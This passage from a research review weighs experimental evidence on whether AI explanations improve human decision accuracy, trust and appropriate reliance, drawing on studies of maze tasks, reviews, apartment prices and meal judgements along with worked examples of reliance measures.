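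Random assignment can deal with self-selection even when users choose whether to open an explanation. Researchers can give a random half of users a button that opens the explanation, then compare everyone who had the button with everyone who didn't, whether or not they pressed it. If the group with the button scores 2 points higher and 40% of its members opened the explanation, the average effect on those who opened it is 5 points (2 divided by 0.4), provided that the button has no effect on users who don't press it.

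Researchers can also control the display themselves. *Less or More* (2025) compared always-on and adaptive explanations of a language model's recommendations with no explanation, all on very small screens. With explanations, people took longer to choose a recommendation but better understood the reasons for it. Here the longer time is an effect of the explanations, because participants did not choose whether to have one.

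Novelty is another reason for heavy use. One data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' inquiry had never used a tool that visualized models, and said this made the tool more trustworthy. Such curiosity may fade within weeks, but researchers can't tell from a one-hour session whether it does.

Participants may also want to please the researchers. Zhu and colleagues recruited clinicians through professional contacts, at hospitals that already used AICare, and a researcher sat with each of them. These conditions give people a reason to explore a feature and speak well of it, though how much they raised the ratings is unknown.

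People may also value a feature that misleads them. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment on a proxy task for matching research papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods believed the highlights helped, yet they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. Control over a system can have a similar effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) describes "customisation bias", in which people trust an output too much because they believe it reflects their own input.

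For the same reason, frequent use can't show that users' trust is warranted. Spillner and colleagues, following earlier work, call trust warranted only when the AI is trustworthy. That depends on how often the AI is right and whether users can tell when it's wrong, and click counts don't measure either.

### Tools tested without a comparison

Studies of interactive explanations still commonly lack a comparison. Kölmel and colleagues name three, from 2021, 2022 and 2024, that each evaluated a single interactive interface without a control condition. They also mention ViCE and AdViCE, two prototypes for exploring counterfactuals, which their designers demonstrated in case studies.

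Parts of the AICare study have the same form, because the clinicians rated only the full system for usefulness, usability and trustworthiness. They gave its features an average of 79.7 out of 100 for usefulness, and the system 5.18 out of 7 for trust. These figures are evidence that this group found AICare useful and were inclined to trust it, but not that the explanations produced that trust, because the clinicians might also have given a 5 to a bare risk score from the same hospital system.

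Ratings like these are more informative when researchers break them down by group. Usability averaged 72 out of 100 among staff at a regional hospital but only about 55 in two departments of a national one. The interviews suggest some reasons for the gap. For example, an obstetrician wanted risk figures for particular weeks of pregnancy instead of general text. A design team could make that change without a control group, then check whether the revised version improves decisions.

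### The case for exploring before testing

Controlled tests can also be harmful if they come too early. Greenberg and Buxton (2008) made this argument about interface design in general in *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*. They described an early design as a sketch with many rough parts. Evaluators who test it as if it were nearly finished will find serious problems, and may reject the idea if they compare it with an established design that people already know. Early testing also encourages a team to polish the one design it has tested when it should still be comparing several ideas.

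Greenberg and Buxton's examples include Sketchpad, a drawing program from 1963 that shaped modern computer graphics. Nobody evaluated it, and they think it would probably have done badly in an evaluation because its controls were complicated and its display was poor. The example shows that a good idea can look bad in its first form, but not how often this happens, because people remember Sketchpad and have forgotten the untested ideas that deserved to fail.

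Greenberg and Buxton also set limits on the argument. They accept a simple demonstration for really novel inventions, but for mainstream systems and modest variations on established ideas they favour demanding tests designed to prove the idea wrong. SHAP and LIME charts have been in use for years, so they call for the demanding tests. Greenberg and Buxton also complain that researchers often set up comparisons that favour the new technique, and so learn little when it does better. Comparing a polished dashboard with a static table is an example.

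Exploratory studies can find faults that no experiment was looking for. One chief physician noticed that AICare's written advice flagged a digestive disease even though the patient's value for that item was zero. An experiment that measured only accuracy would have recorded, at most, a slightly lower score. Exploratory studies are much better evidence of what can go wrong with an explanation than of how much good it does, because a single careful observer can establish that a fault exists, but showing a benefit requires a comparison.

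### Turning an observation into a test

In Kaur and colleagues' inquiry, some data scientists saw the false spike at age 38 in a chart and talked themselves into accepting it. One hypothesis worth testing in a controlled experiment is that explanation charts make data scientists more willing to deploy a flawed model.

Researchers could test it with four randomly assigned groups. Two groups would work with a model trained on sound data, and two with a model trained on data containing the wrongly filled ages. Within each pair, one group would see the data, the model's predictions and its performance figures, and the other would see the charts as well. The main outcome would be how ready participants rated the model for deployment, from 1 to 7. The researchers would also record how many people named the ages as a problem, without asking about age directly, since the question might make them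 suspicious.

Under the hypothesis, the flawed model should get a higher average rating with charts than without them. The groups with sound data help to explain such a result. If charts raised ratings equally for both models, they would be making people more favourable without helping them tell good models from bad. The hypothesis would be wrong if charts raised ratings for the sound model and lowered them for the flawed one, since the charts would then be helping people tell the two apart.

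The original inquiry doesn't show which result is more likely. Four of its eleven participants noticed the ages with the help of charts, but the sample is so small that this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 69%. The rate without charts is unknown.

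## Experiments on decision accuracy with the explanation removed

Several research teams have compared the accuracy of decisions made by people who saw an AI's predictions with explanations and people who saw only its predictions. Most found that the predictions improved accuracy and that the explanations added little or nothing. The main exception is a set of experiments with mazes, in which people could tell from the explanation whether the AI was wrong.

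### Predicting income and reoffending

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from January 2020 with all three basic conditions. Half of its 300 online participants read short profiles and judged whether each person had a high income. The other half judged whether criminal defendants had reoffended within two years. On each task, 50 people worked unaided, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. The rule listed a few facts about the person that were enough to determine the prediction regardless of the other facts. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

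The AI was correct about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. On income, both groups with AI help clearly did better than the unaided group, but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28). On reoffending, none of the groups differed significantly. People followed the AI more often when it was correct than when it was wrong, and the rules did not significantly change this. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help did better than the AI itself, and 10 of them had seen no explanation.

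Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the AI-only group, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improve decisions. But their data don't rule out a modest benefit from explanations. Individual scores varied by roughly 10 percentage points, so with 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either side of any measured difference.

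### An AI no more accurate than its users

On the income task, only one of the 100 people with AI help beat the AI. When an AI is more accurate than nearly all its users, following it more often tends to raise their accuracy, even if they stop thinking. In an earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with AI help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. If an explanation had persuaded these people to accept the AI's answer blindly in an extra tenth of cases, their accuracy would have risen by up to 3.6 points, which is less than they would have gained by leaving every decision to the AI.

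Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, dealt with this problem by choosing questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, and about 100 in each condition passed the screening. Two tasks involved judging whether 50 reviews, of beers or of books, were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of these, and people in pilot studies on 85% to 87%. The third task had 20 logic questions like those in the US law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. Guo, Ustun and Hullman later reanalysed the review data from the final version of the paper, published in 2021.

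When people and the AI are equally accurate, blindly following the AI gains nothing on average, so an explanation can improve results only by helping people tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. On the review tasks, the researchers also paid a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could earn by always agreeing with an AI that was right 84% of the time.

The AI-only group saw the AI's confidence as well as its prediction. Most models can easily supply a confidence figure, and it gives users some warning of likely errors. If the baseline had left it out, an explanation could have appeared to help just by revealing that the AI was unsure, which a single number can also show. Participants did use the figure. Of the 90 who mentioned it in the comments the researchers analysed, about a quarter described a cut-off below which they distrusted the AI.

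On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's prediction and confidence figure were more accurate than either the AI or unaided people, a result called complementary performance. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without explanations and 88% when the AI highlighted the words that most influenced its prediction. The rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is −2.5 to +0.5 points, so any benefit from the highlights was probably very small. Highlights chosen by one of the researchers did no better than automatic ones, and written arguments did not significantly improve accuracy on the logic questions.

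The averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, because people accepted more of its advice in both cases. On book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people shown explanations were about 5 points more accurate than those shown only the confidence figure. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less for books because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

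Another condition in the study highlighted evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but this helps only if they can then find the right answer, and their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly.

### Transparent models and missed mistakes

An explanation can also show how the whole model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some participants saw these amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight, but both versions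 predicted the same price for almost every apartment.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions. They were no more inclined than people with the eight-feature "black box" to follow their model's predictions, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. All the groups with a model did better on ordinary apartments than a group without one.

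The researchers then showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see that figure had the information to spot the mistake, yet their own estimates stayed closer to the model's price than those of participants who couldn't see it.

| Experiment | Change to the design | Did people with the transparent model correct this mistake less? |
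|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,250 people) | – | Yes |
| 2 (750 people) | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 (1,000 people) | People gave their own estimate before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 (800 people) | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The effects were fairly small. The test results imply standardized mean differences (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores) of about 0.2 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second and fourth.

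Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that people were too occupied with the model's figures to notice the unusual number of bathrooms. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. In the first two experiments, participants first guessed the model's prediction and could still see that guess when they gave their own estimate. People with the transparent model guessed more accurately, so they had a higher number in front of them. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guess, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. The warning's success fits the overload account but doesn't prove it, since a warning would also have helped people who had noticed the bathrooms and trusted the model anyway.

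### Seven kinds of explanation against none

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested more kinds of explanation than the other experiments. They randomly assigned 286 people to receive either no explanation or one of seven kinds, including counterfactuals, similar cases, decision trees and the probability of each answer. Participants answered 14 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as which sport someone was training for. A virtual agent suggested answers, five of which were wrong. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and when a suggestion was wrong, the explanation supported it.

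The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, in how often people followed the agent, or in how long they took. However, with only about 36 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a standardized mean difference of nearly 0.5.

Participants also filled in a 30-item questionnaire on how clear and useful the explanations were. The group without explanations completed it too, and its average score was 158, compared with 145 for people who had seen probabilities. Across all participants, those who gave higher ratings got slightly more questions right (a correlation of 0.15). Silva and colleagues take this as a sign that explainability improves performance, but people who found the questions easy may also have found the agent easy to understand. The randomized comparison, which avoids this problem, found no gain in accuracy.

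### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the likely benefit. They doubted that people accept wrong advice simply because they are biased or trusting. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, checking an AI's verdict on a meal by assessing each ingredient it lists is almost as much work as judging the meal without the AI.

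Participants in one study had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze, a task that let the researchers vary the effort required. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and the explanation was a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In pilot studies, unaided people were right 83.5% of the time.

In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggested exit and half also saw the path. On small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to overreliance, defined as choosing the AI's exit when it was wrong. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people with the path overrelied less. The estimated reduction was 1.74 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.89 to 2.76. For medium mazes, the interval was −0.31 to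 2.08, so the path may have reduced overreliance there too. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the path were also more accurate on the largest mazes.

The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right, up..."). The directions described the same kind of route, but participants had to trace it through the maze themselves. People with directions overrelied more than people with highlights, and about as much as people with no explanation. This is strong evidence that the effort of checking matters, but participants were not randomly assigned to highlights or directions. The researchers recruited the directions group later and compared it with the groups from the first study.

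They then made mistakes even more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed the AI when it was wrong, though 15 people are too few to show that overreliance would always disappear.

The fourth study varied the bonus for a correct answer. The 114 participants, all working on large mazes, earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a check always reveals the right exit, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent per maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. Consistent with this, people overrelied less when the bonus was larger. The highlighted path again reduced overreliance, which makes the first study's main result more convincing.

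Vasconcelos and colleagues gave the AI explanations that were ideal for spotting its mistakes, because every wrong answer came with a visible break in the path. A highlighted word in a review, or a fluent argument for a wrong answer, usually has no such visible sign of error.

### Whether an explanation has to verify the answer

Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), turned this idea into a general theory. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that it largely doesn't matter whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning. In a maze task, for example, a person who sees only a suggested exit must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also shows the path, the person can check it quickly and save their effort for the mazes where the path fails.

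They compare this to problems in computer science that are hard to solve but easy to check. It may take a very long search to find out whether a network can be coloured with three colours so that no linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. A failed check tells the user less than a successful one. If the AI's path goes through a wall, the user knows that the AI hasn't found a route to the exit it chose, but still has to find the right exit.

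As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, including the mazes and some question-answering tasks, and all five showed complementary performance. Twenty-one of the other 24 did not. In the remaining three, two of which come from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people achieved complementary performance with the AI's prediction and confidence alone.

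The pattern is striking, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about explanations. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and some of the cases are disputable. For example, they list a 2019 quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as showing complementary performance, but Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it as not showing this.

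Complementary performance, where people assisted by an AI outperform both the AI alone and people alone, is also different from the accuracy gained by adding an explanation. If people score 60% alone, 70% with the AI's prediction and 75% with both the prediction and an explanation, the explanation has added 5 points, even if the AI alone would have scored 80%. Conversely, people may beat the AI with help from its prediction while the explanation adds nothing.

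The decision theory of Guo, Ustun and Hullman offers a reply to the claim that explanations help only by letting people verify answers. In their framework, information is valuable if it improves decisions on average, and it can do that without settling whether any particular answer is right. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person alone is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that the explanation looks odd in half the cases where the AI is wrong and in a tenth of those where it is right. When the explanation looks odd, the AI has only a 44% chance of being right. If the person ignores the AI in those cases (and is still right in 75% of them) and follows it in the rest, their accuracy is 85.5%, which is higher than either could achieve alone, even though the person hasn't verified any answers.

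Fok and Weld partly allow for this by describing verification as a matter of degree and accepting that a list of important features may sometimes reveal an obvious fault in the AI's reasoning. But if any useful clue counts as partial verification, the theory is little more than the claim that explanations help when they contain useful clues. The claim is bolder and more testable if verification means being able to establish whether the answer is right.

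The house-price experiment by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) counts against the claim that explanations help only when they let people verify the AI's answer. Nobody can verify a price from a table of feature weights, yet the table with highlighted features still slightly improved people's estimates in that artificial setting. Verification may still be the most reliable way for an explanation to help.

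### What separates the positive results from the null ones

| Task and explanation | AI's accuracy compared with unaided people's | Does the explanation make checking cheap? | Incremental effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and reoffending, rules | Higher | No | None detected |
| Reviews, highlighted words | About equal | No | None detected overall |
| Logic questions, written arguments | About equal | No | None detected overall |
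| Apartment prices, visible workings | Higher on ordinary apartments | No | None detected on ordinary apartments; fewer corrections of a large mistake in three of four experiments |
| Everyday questions, seven kinds | Not measured | Mostly no | None detected |
| Large mazes, written directions | About equal | No | None detected |
| Large mazes, highlighted path | About equal | Yes | Less overreliance, higher accuracy |

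The effort needed to check the AI's answer best distinguishes these results. Comparing the two maze explanations is the most informative because they differ in little besides that effort. The task also has to be hard, because on small mazes people could find the exit so easily that the highlighted path saved them almost no work.

The AI's accuracy helps to explain some older positive results. Alufaisan and colleagues cite two experiments in which explanations improved decisions beyond the prediction alone, one on fake hotel reviews (2019) and the other on the fat content of meals (2020). In both, the AI was far more accurate than people (about 87% against 51% for the hotel reviews and 75% against 46% for the meals), so explanations could have raised scores just by persuading people to follow the AI more often. Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that explanations may work better with intuitive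 material such as text and photographs. That is a less likely reason, because explanations didn't improve overall accuracy on beer and book reviews, which are also intuitive. The income task shows that explanations don't always improve decisions even when the AI is more accurate than people.

Today's language models answer law-school logic questions far more accurately than Bansal and colleagues' model, which got 65% right. If the study were repeated with a current model, explanations could raise people's average accuracy just by making them more likely to accept the model's answers. Researchers would therefore need to report separately what people did when the model was wrong.

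Written explanations, both arguments for an answer to a logic question and directions through a maze, have so far done poorly compared with AI-only conditions. The arguments were written by people, and a language model might write more useful ones. The 2026 experiments by Hong and Roth and by Shu and colleagues can't show whether it would, because neither had a separate AI-only group.

Even the best positive result, from the maze experiments, is in some doubt because the AI-only baseline group saw a suggested exit with no confidence figure. If the AI had marked the mazes it was unsure about, people might have known which ones to solve themselves, and the highlighted path might have helped less.

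## Experiments on trust and reliance

Two groups can make equally accurate decisions while using an AI's advice very differently. One group might accept nearly all of the advice, including the mistakes, while the other rejects some of the mistakes along with some good advice. To tell these groups apart, researchers have to record responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. Many researchers also ask participants how much they trust the AI, and some have compared those answers with the participants' behavior.

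### What trust questionnaires ask

In a trust questionnaire, participants rate a list of statements, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used four statements, including "The AI can be trusted to provide reliable support" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". People who rated one statement highly tended to rate the others highly too, so the average is a consistent measure of an attitude, though that attitude may not affect their decisions.

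The Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, from 2000, measures trust in separate sections on how reliable and how technically competent people find a system, whether they understand how to operate it, and how attached they feel to it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, left out the sections on understanding and attachment because they didn't suit a short online task. Such changes are reasonable, but because of them, participants in two studies that use the same questionnaire may have answered different questions.

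Some researchers use a single statement to measure trust. In their 2020 meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked participants after every four meals whether they trusted the AI to assess the fat content of food. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of how autonomous systems explain their actions, asked one trust question after every scenario and also used a longer scale once participants had seen all three scenarios for a system. A single question is easy to repeat, so researchers can use it to track changes in trust during a session, but the result depends heavily on how people interpret one sentence.

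Explanations often raise trust scores. In a loan-approval task, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found average trust of 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones and 4.22 with interactive ones. Novices responded most to having an explanation, while experts' trust better matched the quality of the two AI systems they tried. These scores don't measure whether participants made better loan decisions.

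### Measuring what people do with advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the AI's advice. Researchers can split it by whether the advice was right, which separates overreliance (following wrong advice) from underreliance (rejecting right advice).

People can agree with an AI without relying on it, because they may have reached the same answer by themselves. Many researchers therefore have participants decide alone, see the AI's advice and then decide again. The switch rate is how often participants change to the AI's answer when it differs from their first.

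Schemmer and colleagues turned this procedure into two measures of appropriate reliance:

- **Relative AI reliance** = cases where the person changes a wrong first answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person keeps a right first answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

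Suppose someone judges 20 cases, each with two possible answers.

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%, and relative self-reliance is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%. The agreement rate is also 75%, since the final answer matches the AI's in 15 of the 20 cases, but in 11 of those 15 the person had already chosen that answer. The person ends up with the AI's wrong answer three times, but only once because the advice changed their mind. The two new measures use only nine of the 20 cases, so a study needs many decisions to estimate them well.

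Researchers have not settled on one definition of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used behaviour to measure it. The review excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, because none of these separates good reliance from bad. The remaining 22 still defined it in three ways, and the two most common definitions appeared in ten studies each.

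Explanations and other attempts to improve reliance had positive effects in seven of the studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Some of that disagreement may come from the measures the studies used. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so the review offers little evidence about experts.

### The same accuracy with more overreliance

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Without explanations, people follow its right advice 85% of the time and its wrong advice 40% of the time. With explanations, they follow right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time.

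| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (correct decision) | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct decision) | 12 | 8 |
| Right advice rejected (mistake) | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong advice followed (mistake) | 8 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy hasn't changed, but overreliance has risen from 40% to 60%. People have also become worse at telling good advice from bad, because the gap between how often they follow right and wrong advice has shrunk from 45 percentage points to 30. If their job is to catch the AI's mistakes, the explanations have done harm, because people now catch 8 of the 20 mistakes instead of 12.

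A trust questionnaire could easily miss this. People now accept 84 pieces of advice instead of 76, and they might well report more trust. A researcher who counted higher trust as success would then recommend the explanations.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, analyse how accuracy and reliance depend on each other. With two possible answers, the relationship is simple. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, then

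change in accuracy = p × (increase in following right advice) − (1 − p) × (increase in following wrong advice).

In the example, the change in accuracy is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0 points. If people's behaviour changed in the same way but the AI were right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise by 2.5 points, and at 60% it would fall by 5 points. The same explanations could therefore look helpful in one study and harmful in another just because the researchers chose a different mix of cases.

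An explanation can also increase trust by hiding a model's faults. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. Even honest explanations can lead to overreliance. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation based on a series of experiments, reports that explanations by analogy and chat-style explanations may have this effect by making people think they understand an AI better than they do.

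### How closely trust matches behaviour

In one of the early experiments, Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance*, compared versions of an artwork recommender with and without an explanation of why the system had chosen a work. People accepted more of the recommendations when they saw the explanations, but they didn't trust the system more. The researchers would have missed the effect on behaviour if they had measured only trust. Accepting more recommendations helps people only if they like the works they accept.

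An average trust score can also stay the same while people's judgements become better informed. In a companion paper, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence of a content-based recommender* (2008), Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues found that users' opinions of the system's competence were related to one measure of its actual competence only when they saw explanations. This is only suggestive, because a relationship can appear in just one group by chance.

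In a 2020 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues used a task with right answers, so they could test whether trust predicted performance. They randomly assigned 102 people to judge the fat content of meals unaided, with an AI's advice, or with advice and explanations. The explanations were lists of ingredients for half the meals and photographs of similar plates for the other half.

| | Unaided | AI-only | With explanations |
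|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 19 | 65 |
| Accuracy | 46% | 68% | 74% |
| Trust (out of 5) | – | 3.17 | 3.56 |

Trust and accuracy both rose in this study. But the evidence for the 6-point gain in accuracy is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as if they were independent.

Participants did not perform better with the explanation they trusted more. They rated their trust at 3.68 for the ingredient lists and 3.44 for the similar plates. They did about equally well with both when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they got 48% of cases right with the ingredient lists and 63% with the similar plates. This comparison is more reliable because each person saw both kinds of explanation and the analysis accounted for that. The researchers repeated the experiment with almost the same design and got the same main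 results.

The proxy task, in which people guessed the AI's decision, would not have revealed this difference in performance. Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people have to study the explanation to guess the AI's decision but can skip it when making their own. In a third study, they asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely. The group was too small to be sure, but the result suggests caution in using think-aloud sessions to choose between designs.

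Spillner and colleagues (2026) measured the link between trust and reliance in a study where 298 people predicted whether university students would drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI with or without explanations, and to decide in one step or two. Reported trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, which means that differences in trust account for about 6% of the variation in agreement. People who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust than others but followed the AI about as often.

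Explanations raised average trust from 3.20 to 3.34 out of 5 when people decided in two steps, but lowered it from 3.25 to 3.09 when they decided in one. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance with either procedure. The two-step procedure increased overreliance, although a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found a reduction. A study's procedure for measuring reliance can therefore change how much people rely on the AI, but the direction of the change isn't settled.

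Some studies find a stronger link. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI and how often they followed its advice. The answers account for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they did so, so a questionnaire can give some idea of who will follow an AI, but a much poorer idea of who will follow it only when it is right.

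### Effects of explanations on reliance

Schemmer and colleagues used their two measures in an experiment with 199 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. The AI's overall accuracy was about 86%, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the AI's advice, and the other also saw LIME highlights of the words that had influenced it.

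With the highlights, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%. Average trust barely differed (4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them), so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that would also have clearly reduced self-reliance. But the test results imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 19 points for the rise in AI reliance and about −10 to +5 points for the change in self-reliance, so self-reliance could have fallen by as much as AI reliance rose.

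In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanations (the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 1.0% to 24.6%). They also had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature-based explanations. The examples seem to have made people more willing to give up their own answers, including correct ones.

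Explanations can increase appropriate reliance on average without helping people reject wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations with two forms of AI advice and found that they raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form and 3.8 with the other. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. The improvement therefore came from people following more of the right advice, and there was no evidence that the explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

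The difficulty of the decision may also matter. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that feature-based explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, explanations helped most on the hardest mazes. The two results are compatible because anyone can check a path through a maze, but judging whether a highlighted feature makes sense requires some knowledge of the subject.

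The format of an explanation might also affect whether people change their minds. In the 2025 paper *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner and colleagues analysed the cases where the AI disagreed with people's first answer about a student. People switched 48% of the time when the AI was right (relative AI reliance) and 34% when it was wrong, so they kept their own answer in 66% of the latter cases (relative self-reliance). Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text explanations and 4.9 times as high with bar charts, but not significantly different with highlights.

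Text was especially persuasive for people who had never used AI. They switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3% of the time) as when it was right (76.7%). However, the researchers tested text and bar charts in a second round, with a different AI from the one they used for highlights and no explanation, which could account for some of the difference. The 146 people from the first round also appear to be the two-step participants in the 2026 paper, since the group sizes, task and AI match. If so, the two papers are not independent evidence.

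### Revealing the prediction and explanation in turn

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effects of a prediction and its explanation on the same decision. They gave 27 master's students picture puzzles, each a grid with one panel missing. Students first answered alone. They could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced a different model.

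| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction improved accuracy, but confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. Cohen and colleagues then split the results by whether the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 33.67% (33 of 98 answers) both before and after the explanation. When it was right, accuracy went from 64.81% (70 of 108) to 62.04% (67 of 108), an apparent decline of only three answers. The experiment gives no sign that the explanations helped people catch mistakes, but it is too small to rule out a useful effect.

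A staged reveal shows what changes after each addition. The same person answers the same puzzle three times, so differences in people's ability or the puzzles' difficulty can't produce the change.

But the explanation always comes last, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of looking at the puzzle again, as in Hong and Roth's experiment. The students had also committed to an answer twice by then, which may have made them less willing to change it. In everyday use, people often see the prediction and explanation together. Researchers could check whether the difference matters by adding a group that sees everything at once.

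Cohen and colleagues ended each block of puzzles once a student had disagreed with the AI four times. All 206 answers in the split analysis come from disagreements, and the AI was right in only 52% of them, although the students had been told that it was right about 76% of the time. The accuracy figures therefore cover only these disagreements and would probably be different in ordinary use.

The same paper reports two experiments in which separate groups saw the prediction alone or with something else. On the picture puzzles, with 20 people per group, accuracy was 24.6% unaided and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI help. Explanations made no significant difference. The results were very different on law-school logic questions, where each group again had 20 people and the AI was right on six of ten questions.

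| Help | Right advice followed | AI's mistakes corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
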